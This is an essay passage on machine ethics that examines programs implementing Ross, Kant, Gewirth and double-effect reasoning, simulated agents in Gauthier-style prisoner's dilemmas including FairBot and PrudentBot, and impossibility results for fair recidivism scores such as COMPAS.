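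Anderson and colleagues first tried to supply the missing rule with a program called W.D., after Ross. It scored each action on all seven duties, multiplied the scores by weights and added them up. When its answer differed from the one people thought right, it adjusted the weights. Anderson and colleagues came to think that weights could not express how duties interact, and took a different approach in MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical ethics.

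MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's well-known list of principles for medical ethics: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy.

In one case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection otherwise likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for nonmaleficence and +2 for beneficence, because the drug would prevent severe harm and greatly improve his life, but −1 for autonomy, because it questions his wishes. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence, −2 for beneficence and the full +2 for autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again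 has the higher total, 3 to −2, but the experts say to accept his refusal.

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. Each number in the table is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| The refusal | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Drug that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
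| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, by a patient who denies having cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery for a large facial growth, by a patient resigned to being an outcast | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

No fixed positive weights give the right verdict in both the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. If *n*, *b* and *a* are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic verdict requires 4*n* + 4*b* < 3*a*, or *n* + *b* < 0.75*a*. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or *n* + *b* > *a*. This conflict depends on the scoring scale, so it doesn't establish how duties combine. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the right verdict in all four cases.

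MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming instead of weights. This method searches for rules that cover every example marked true and none marked false. Each expert verdict that one action was preferable to another became a true example, and the same pair with the actions swapped became a false one. The program took the true examples one at a time and looked for a rule that restricted as few duties as possible. For the antibiotic case, it found that an action is preferable if it is at least 3 points ahead on autonomy, whatever its other scores. An action can be that far ahead only if it accepts a fully autonomous refusal. The rule for the facial surgery case required the preferable action to be at least 3 points ahead on beneficence and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

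The four rules it learned amount to one principle. A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

The scheme allows three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, so there are only 18 possible cases. Anderson and Anderson report that the principle gives the correct answer in the 14 cases that were not used in training. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those answers can be inferred from the four training verdicts. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the most harm and the most benefit are at stake, then presumably the doctor should accept one when less is at stake, so the antibiotic verdict settles all nine cases of fully autonomous refusal. Similar reasoning from the other three verdicts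 settles seven more. The program had to go beyond such inferences only in the two cases where a less than autonomous refusal would allow harm but would not deprive the patient of any improvement in quality of life.

### Had nobody stated the principle before?

Anderson and Anderson believe that the principle was implicit in the ethicists' judgements but no one had stated it. If they are right, MedEthEx is a good example of what the repair view predicts.

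The claim may be true of the exact principle, but other philosophers had already stated much of the idea. The verdicts came from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's discussion of similar cases in *Deciding for Others* (1989), which also defends a sliding scale, on which patients must show greater competence to refuse a treatment when refusing it is more dangerous. Joel Feinberg had already defended "soft paternalism", the view that we may interfere with someone's dangerous choice if it isn't substantially voluntary, or interfere temporarily to find out whether it is. These writers mainly asked when to override a choice, while MedEthEx only determines when to ask again. Its modest contribution is a definite line between harm and benefit, since any preventable harm justifies asking again, but a small lost benefit does not.

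Most of the moral judgement is made in assigning the scores. Someone has to decide that a religious refusal is fully autonomous, while the refusal of a man resigned to being an outcast is not. A doctor with no sympathy for religion might treat the first patient's belief like an irrational fear and score the refusal as less autonomous. MedEthEx asks the user questions based on what ethicists know about such cases, but the user still has to answer them. A defender of the limit view could say that the program only moves Ross's uncodified judgement from the end of the process to the beginning.

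*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* makes the different objection that the Andersons beg the question against utilitarians. They favour Ross partly because his theory allows needed exceptions to single-principle theories, but a utilitarian denies that the exceptions are needed. The chapter proposes that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, which means choosing an option with good enough expected results. MedEthEx can't settle this disagreement, because it learned from ethicists who already accepted the exceptions.

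### Letting the machine ask for more duties

The Andersons' later program GenEth (2014) built up its list of duties in a dialogue with an ethicist instead of starting with a fixed list. They had explained the idea in their earlier article. If two cases have the same scores but ethicists give different verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist to identify what differs between them. Either one case has a morally relevant feature that nobody has mentioned, or the scale is too coarse.

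Adding features until the machine matches the ethicists' verdicts is a good way to find gaps in a theory, but it ignores the possibility that the ethicists made a mistake. With enough new features, the machine could fit any set of verdicts, including prejudiced ones. Particularists could also point out that the list of features might never stop growing. To tell whether the principles are improving, researchers would have to test them on new cases without adding more features.

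In a test of principles from the program GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. That agreement is high, but more than half the questions came from cases the program had been trained on. The test also measured agreement with ethicists in only a few chosen areas, so it provides little evidence about cases where ethicists disagree with one another.

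Anderson and Anderson thought machines should probably not act where ethicists lack a consensus. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral decision, and that keeping driverless cars off the road would give up the chance to prevent many accidents. Susan Anderson later moved towards this view. In an interview that Anderson, Anderson and colleagues published in 2021 as *Towards Moral Machines*, she suggested letting the public vote on what driverless cars should do when someone may die. This might persuade people to accept the cars, which she expects to cause fewer deaths than human drivers. That is a sensible reason to hold a vote, but the vote would only stipulate an answer to the moral question ethicists couldn't settle, without giving any reason to think the majority is right about a particular crash.

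### Programming Kant's test

Kant's universal-law test seems well suited to a computer because it checks whether a principle would still work if everyone acted on it. In "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers considered three ways of programming the test and identified what each would need, but he didn't build the machine.

In the simplest version, the machine takes a maxim (the principle behind an action), replaces "I" with "everyone", and rejects the maxim if the result contradicts itself. But very few wicked maxims produce a contradiction this way. "Everyone who needs money makes a lying promise" describes a bad world, but a logically possible one. The contradiction Kant had in mind appears only if one adds that people in such a world would stop believing promises.

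A second version therefore adds common knowledge about how people behave. This knowledge has many exceptions. For example, people sometimes go on believing a known liar. So the machine needs a logic that lets it withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information. Programmers also have to decide which generalisations to include and what counts as an exception. Kant's theory doesn't settle these choices, and the verdict may depend on them.

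In the third version, the machine checks each new maxim against the ones it has already accepted. Suppose it has accepted "always answer questions truthfully" and then checks "always keep a friend's secrets". The two conflict when somebody asks about a secret. If the machine keeps whichever it accepted first, another machine that checked the maxims in the opposite order will end up with a different morality. Powers saw that the machine would need rules of priority but left open what they should be, so this version has a problem much like Ross's.

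Philosophers, including Hegel in the early nineteenth century, had already complained that Kant's test gives no answers unless one adds some content to it. Powers described more precisely what is missing from each version.

In "Automated Kantian Ethics" (2022), Lavanya Singh automated Kant's test for maxims using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for some of them. She adopted the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of the test, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on the maxim. The user enters the relevant facts and a maxim, which consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The system can then try to prove that acting on the maxim is wrong.

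While developing the system, Singh found a contradiction caused by badly described maxims whose circumstances already included the act or the goal, such as "when eating breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Excluding them made the logic consistent. She also argued that they were never proper maxims, because a maxim should help someone decide what to do, and a person who is already eating breakfast has nothing left to decide. She made the change to fix a program, but Kantians have reason to accept it anyway, which makes it one of the clearer cases of programming contributing to ethics.

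The restriction leaves a more serious problem, which is how to describe an act. A man's maxim could be to make a lying promise when he needs money, it is a Tuesday and he is wearing odd socks. Few people would be in those circumstances, so lenders would go on believing promises and his maxim would pass. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's test is useless without a rule for which descriptions of an act are relevant. A Kantian can say that the socks are not part of the man's real reason for lying, but someone has to recognise that before entering the maxim.

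### Checking an argument for a supreme moral principle

The programs for Ross and Kant applied a theory without testing whether it was true. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller (2018) instead used Isabelle to check an argument that a moral principle is true. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argues that anyone who acts at all must accept a supreme moral principle or contradict themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows.

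1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them.
5. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has it.

Gewirth concluded that we must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own.

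If the argument worked, any rational agent, including a rational machine, would have to accept its moral principle. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, partly because its steps are hard to state precisely. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to choose a logic that could handle necessity, obligation and the word "I". They also had to state premises that the summary above leaves out. One is that whatever people need for a good purpose is itself good. Another is that people can have or lack freedom and well-being. A third is, roughly, that if something is possible and an agent must regard it as good, then it ought to be the case. They treated a right as an obligation on other people not to interfere.

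Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from these premises. But the move from step 3 to step 4, which critics had already objected to, depends mostly on the premise about obligation. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something does not give anyone a right to it. An egoist could agree that he must value his own freedom and still deny that anyone else ought to do anything about it. Isabelle can't determine whether the egoist is wrong, because it checks only what follows from the premises.

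Fuenmayor and Benzmüller made the disagreement easier to settle. A critic can no longer just say that the argument contains a gap, and has to reject one of the listed premises. Gewirth's defenders know which premise most needs support, but until they provide it, that premise is closer to a stipulation than to a discovery.

Benzmüller and others have since applied similar methods to legal rules. Rautenbach and Keet (2020) describe an example in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*. If a company has unlawfully processed a European citizen's data, the system infers that the company ought to erase the data. They point out that the system could not decide whether some amount of harm outweighs a benefit. To do that, it would need the kind of rule the Andersons were trying to learn.

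### Double effect and the case against top-down design

Wallach and Allen doubted that programmers could build moral agents by writing ethical theories into them. In *Moral Machines*, they considered utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Asimov's laws, and concluded that top-down theorising was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They also doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws, because people's moral intuitions are so complex.

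A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answered by citing a program that Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had described in 2007. It applies the doctrine of double effect to variants of the runaway-train problem. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of achieving something good, but not as a means to it. The program works out the consequences of each possible action, discards any action that uses someone's death as a means, and chooses the best remaining outcome. It diverts the train towards one person to save five, because the five would be saved even if nobody were on the other track. It rejects pushing a man off a bridge into the train's path, because that would use his body to stop the train.

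The doctrine doesn't fully explain how to tell a means from a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya dealt with this by describing the causes and effects in each case themselves, but some cases are hard to describe. Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so the train will reach the five people from the other direction unless it hits a man on the loop. His body stops the train, as in the bridge case, yet many people still think it is permissible to divert the train. To explain why, Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. She worked it out without a computer, and Pereira and Saptawijaya later programmed it too.

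Rautenbach and Keet modelled four ethical theories so that one machine could switch between them, and worked out whether each would divert a runaway train from five people towards one worker. They say Kant's theory forbids diverting it, because that would treat the worker as a mere means to saving lives. Pereira and Saptawijaya consider the worker's death only a side effect, and a Kantian could well agree with them, since the plan would succeed even if the worker were absent. The theory's verdict in this case depends on how the programmers interpret the word "means".

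To program egoism, Rautenbach and Keet had to decide whose interests the machine should serve. They stipulated the train company's, and had the machine divert the train partly because five deaths would make a worse headline than one. Bentham's utilitarianism gives the same verdict for a very different reason, so a correct verdict alone doesn't show that a programmer has put in a good theory.

The double-effect program answers part of Wallach and Allen's case by showing that a top-down system can reproduce some fairly complex intuitions. Its logic also gives people a rationale they can understand, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But the program deals with only a few simplified cases in which the programmers have already stated who will die and why. A system on a real railway would have to work that out quickly from sensor data, a problem that worried Wallach and Allen.

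Pereira and Saptawijaya grounded the program in research by Marc Hauser and John Mikhail, who found that people from different backgrounds largely agree about these cases. That agreement is a reasonable basis for designing a machine that people will accept, but it gives less support to double effect as a moral theory, because people could agree and still be mistaken.

The reviewer also suggests that many machines don't need a general theory. A lift is in effect a robot train, but the runaway-train problem doesn't arise because the shaft keeps people off the track. Similarly, Ronald Arkin's design for military robots relies on agreed international rules of war, so it doesn't depend on resolving controversies about utilitarianism and Kant. This is good advice for engineers who want functional morality in one setting, but it means philosophers would learn little from their success about which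 theory is right.

### The theory that programmers left out

Stenseke (2021) points out in *Artificial virtuous agents* that none of the systems in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey focused mainly on virtue ethics. He thinks this is because rules and calculations are easier to program than character. He also warns that programmers tend to pick convenient features of a theory and ignore how they fit into the rest of an agent's life. MedEthEx, for example, is programmed with duties but cannot become more perceptive through experience.

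Stenseke proposes treating each virtue as a function that a neural network can learn. A robot would develop these functions by acting and receiving a reward that represents eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for living well. He thinks different machines need different virtues, so a companion robot for old people should not have the same ones as a driverless car. He accepts that his approach means giving up on capturing everything virtue ethics says about human beings.

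Somebody still has to decide what the reward measures. The companion robot's reward might measure how contented an old woman seems, how healthy she is, or how much she can do for herself. These can conflict if she would rather stay in her chair than take the walk her doctor recommends. Aristotle's account of human flourishing might help her decide whether to go, but it doesn't specify which result should count as success for the robot.

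## What did simulated agents show about whether it is rational to be moral?

The programs described so far applied a moral theory that their makers had already accepted. Peter Danielson instead asked whether agents that pursue only their own payoffs would have any reason to accept moral constraints. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he reported that his "moral robots", which were computer programs, did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games.

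He was developing an argument from David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier thought he had justified voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone. Instrumental rationality is being good at getting what one wants, whatever that is.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two collectors agree to swap records by post. They will never deal with each other again, and each must post a parcel before the other's arrives. If both send the record they promised, each gains 2. If both send an empty box, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat has both records and gains 4, while the other loses 1. In the table, your payoff comes first.

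| | The other sends | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You send** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **You cheat** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

You do better by cheating whatever the other collector does. If they send, you get 4 instead of 2, and if they cheat, you get 0 instead of −1. The other collector can reason the same way, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call sending "cooperating" and cheating "defecting".

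The problem is easier if the same people play repeatedly. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that played the repeated game. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Gauthier thought this had little to do with morality, because someone who keeps promises only to gain more later isn't constraining their self-interest. A purely self-interested player may use Tit for Tat for most of a long game, but will cheat on a round it knows is the last. The kind of player Gauthier had in mind would still cooperate on that round with a partner it expected to do the same.

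### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever it expects to be best for itself, so it defects in a one-shot dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates if it expects to do better that way than it would if nobody cooperated, and otherwise defects. It accepts a payoff of 2 when it could have gotten 4 by defecting, but it doesn't cooperate with an agent it expects to defect.

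In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) gives the simplest form of the argument, which assumes that everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is. If half the collectors are constrained maximizers, each of them gains 2 from a swap with another constrained maximizer and nothing from any other swap, for an average of 1. A straightforward maximizer gains nothing, because nobody will cooperate with him.

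People aren't that easy to read. Gauthier therefore also considers agents who are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell how they are disposed but sometimes get it wrong. He rescales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u′* and mutual defection *u*, with *u′* the larger. The calculation also needs three probabilities:

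- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one will manage to exploit it.

In all other meetings both agents defect and get *u*. A constrained maximizer gains *u′* − *u* on top of this when it cooperates with another of its kind, and loses *u* when someone exploits it. It can therefore expect

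*u* + *rp*(*u′* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*.

A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 1 − *u* whenever he exploits someone, so he can expect

*u* + *rq*(1 − *u*).

The first amount is larger than the second if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*u′* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/[*r*(*u′* − *u*)].

The first term on the right compares what an agent gains by exploiting with what it gains by cooperating. The second is the loss from meeting defectors, which grows as cooperators become rarer.

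If *u* is 1/3, *u′* is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if *p* is more than three times *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained maximizer can expect 0.40 and the straightforward maximizer does better, with about 0.47. For the record collectors, whose payoffs rescale to *u* = 1/5 and *u′* = 3/5, the threshold is 2.5.

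If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, the threshold in Gauthier's example rises from 3 to 11. So the argument is weakest when most people cheat, which is when a reason to be honest would be most useful. Gauthier can accept this, because he claims only that constraint is rational under certain conditions.

A more serious objection is that the formula treats the share of constrained maximizers as fixed while an agent decides whether to be one. If everyone is deciding at once, the share depends on their decisions. Mintoff points out that Gauthier wants agents in a prisoner's dilemma to treat other people's choices as responsive to their own, but lets them ignore this when they choose a disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still concluded that the calculation works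 only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

It's also unclear how people could bind themselves to a disposition. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, complains that Gauthier never specifies a mechanism for doing so. A collector may sincerely resolve to be honest and then notice, while packing the box, that he would still do better by leaving it empty.

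Both objections matter less for programs. A programmer can send a program into an existing population, and the program will follow its instructions even when it would gain by breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions people form during a game. But a program's success doesn't give the collector with the empty box a reason to fill it.

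### What Danielson's programs did

Danielson wrote his agents in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a way to derive answers from them. His agents could read and run one another's code, so they were transparent in Gauthier's sense.

Suppose a programmer gives two agents, Ann and Bob, the obvious rule for a constrained maximizer, which is to cooperate if the other agent cooperates with you. To work out whether Ann cooperates, the computer must first work out whether Bob does, but that depends on whether Ann cooperates. The computer therefore loops forever without reaching an answer.

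Two people could get stuck in much the same way. Mintoff explains that if each knows the other is a constrained maximizer, each knows only that the other will cooperate *if* she expects cooperation. It doesn't follow that either will expect it, so both may wait for the other and fail to cooperate.

Defining constrained maximizers instead as agents who cooperate with all and only constrained maximizers is circular, and gives nobody an independent way to tell who is one. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate sign, such as readiness to return a favour. That avoids the circularity, provided people can detect this readiness in someone who hasn't yet had a chance to show it.

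According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with copies of itself. It loops against some possible programs but scores well against familiar ones.

He also wrote an agent that scores better, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with agents that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate in either case, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it and gets 4, while a constrained maximizer gets only 2. The table gives each agent's payoff if it plays once against each of the four kinds, including its own.

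| Agent | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against constrained maximizer | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Unconditional defector | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Gauthier was right that a constrained agent can do better than one that always defects. But the most successful agent in the simulations, the reciprocal cooperator, takes advantage of the most generous agents. Without them, it would tie with the constrained maximizer.

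This makes it harder to claim that it is rational to be moral. Most of us think it is worse to cheat someone who would never cheat us back, so a theory that recommends doing so seems to describe something other than morality. Danielson still considered reciprocal cooperation the rational disposition.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can avoid the endless loop by comparing its opponent's code with its own and cooperating only if they are identical. This works but is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

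*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier method. Its program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of running the opponent. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because a program's text can be coded as a number.

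A proof can show what a program will do without anyone running it, just as we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair. A practical version of FairBot would check only proofs up to some maximum length, so its search would always end.

When FairBot plays against another FairBot, each might find a proof that the other will cooperate, or neither might and both would defect. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which happens. Under this theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows.

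1. Suppose there is a proof of X.
2. Then there is a proof that each FairBot cooperates, and the other one will find it.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates, so both cooperate and X is true.
4. This reasoning relies only on the programs' code, so arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof of X, then X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of X.
6. So both FairBots find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

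Löb's theorem justifies the fifth step, even though we only supposed in the first that there was a proof. The theorem is proved by constructing a sentence, L, that means "if there is a proof of L, then X is true". Suppose there is a proof of L. We can check that proof within arithmetic, so we can also prove there that L has a proof. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of X, and by step 4 X is then true. So if there is a proof of L, then X is true. This is what L means, so we have now proved L, and X follows.

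The result depends on what the agents do when they find no proof. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect, they will defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The same argument shows this when X is the statement that both programs defect.

If everything that arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can get more than 2 against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the proof and shows that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither programmer could gain by submitting a different program. The two FairBots don't need the same code or even the same programming language.

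Like Gauthier's agent, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot exploits it, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass the test.

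The extra test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To prove that FairBot won't find such a proof, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes that consistency as an axiom.

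Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to stay home. The virus could have mutated to make her much sicker but didn't, and it can't respond to her decision, so it can be described as an unconditional cooperator. Yet nobody thinks she should repay it by going out and infecting her friends.

That seems right about viruses, but we don't owe a virus anything, whereas a person who is generous to everyone has interests and can be wronged. Barasz and colleagues say that if someone cared about viruses as much as about her healthy friends, the payoffs would change and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. So their agents can take account of a generous person's interests only if somebody has already put those interests into the payoffs.

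### Was this a flaw found and repaired?

The endless loop is one of the better examples for the repair view. Gauthier's definition didn't settle what two constrained maximizers would do, and a person who followed it exactly would have the same problem as the program. FairBot's rule isn't circular, and two agents that follow it will provably cooperate.

Programming only partly explains how the problem was found and fixed. Campbell and other critics had already found it by reading Gauthier's book carefully, although a program that never stops is harder to ignore than a gap in an argument. The fix came from logic. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their own results.

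The repair also falls short of Gauthier's aim, which was to give people a reason to be moral. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their agents exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, which deals with part of this problem. But people can't read each other's code. The translucent people in Gauthier's formula still have to rely on fallible impressions, and Barasz and colleagues see only the slightest resemblance between how their agents read each other and how people do.

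Nor has anyone found an agent that does best against all opponents. For any agent, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. It would reward the most gullible agents and punish PrudentBot. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but such examples show that we can't call a disposition rational without specifying who else is playing. Gauthier's formula already suggested this, because its threshold depends on how many constrained maximizers there are.

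### Are these agents moral at all?

One objection is that we can learn little about morality from agents that have only payoffs and rules. They have no character or relationships, and they never grew up among other people. A payoff of 2 might stand for money, pride or the pleasure of working together, and one scale probably can't measure all three. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, honesty is also part of a good life, not just a means to one. Showing that honesty is advantageous would then give people the wrong sort of reason to be honest. Kant made a similar complaint about a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business.

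Danielson could reply that he assumed self-interest because it is the hardest case, and that he never claimed people are selfish. If even agents who care only about themselves have reason to cooperate, other agents presumably do too. Mintoff adds that unselfish people can also face a prisoner's dilemma, because one can arise whenever people care about different things. For example, two parents might each pay for a tutor to get their child ahead of the other's. Both parents end up poorer and neither child is ahead, although neither parent acted selfishly.

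This is a good defence of the method for studying cooperation between agents who can help or harm one another. But morality also includes duties to those who can't do either. The baby in Wallach's cellar can't return a favour or retaliate, so an agent that considers only its own payoffs has no such reason to protect it. A better way of proving what others will do wouldn't give it one. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Most people would conclude that such a morality is at best part of ethics.

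## Do moral principles contradict each other once they are made exact?

Gauthier's agents considered only their own advantage, but most people accept several moral principles, and state them loosely enough that they seem compatible. Stating them exactly sometimes makes it possible to prove that no agent could satisfy them all. The best-known proofs of this kind followed a dispute about a program that American courts use.

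### Two standards for a fair risk score

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Courts have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its questionnaire includes questions about previous arrests, work and housing, but not race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants.

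ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' risk scores in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

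Northpointe replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both races. The reporters' own tables largely support this. Among those with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Each side had measured something real, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a program can rarely satisfy both. Her argument uses four quantities, which can differ from group to group:

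- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label, out of everyone who doesn't reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label, out of everyone who reoffends.

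They are related by the equation

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. To see why, suppose each group has 1,000 members, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
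| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high-risk if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. The designers could equalise these mislabelling rates by giving high-risk labels to 120 more non-reoffenders in the other group. But then only half of that group's high-risk labels would be right, and a judge would have reason to take the label less seriously for that group.

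In Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, with white defendants matching the black figures, the white false positive rate would have been about 27 per cent, still well below the 45 per cent for black defendants. These base rates may be misleading because ProPublica counted new arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the conflict between the fairness measures comes from policing.

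Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first of their three conditions, calibration within groups, means that if a program gives some people in a group a 30 per cent risk of reoffending, about 30 per cent of them reoffend. The other two, the balance conditions, require that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. A program can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

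Both proofs hold however the predictions are made, so they apply to human judges too. A judge whose hunches had a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups would produce the table above. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, showed 400 online participants 50 short descriptions each of real defendants. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants' predictions were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS's 65 per cent. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that for both the participants and COMPAS, the false positive rate was close to 40 per cent for black defendants and below 30 per cent for white ones. This problem is therefore not an example of something human judgement can handle and machines can't.

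### How serious is the conflict?

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups and found many models that nearly satisfied several fairness criteria at once. The criteria conflict only slightly when base rates are similar. If the base rates in the example above were 22 and 20 per cent, the false positive rates would be 5.6 and 5 per cent, a difference few people would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their conditions can nearly hold together only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, and neither was close to true in Broward County.

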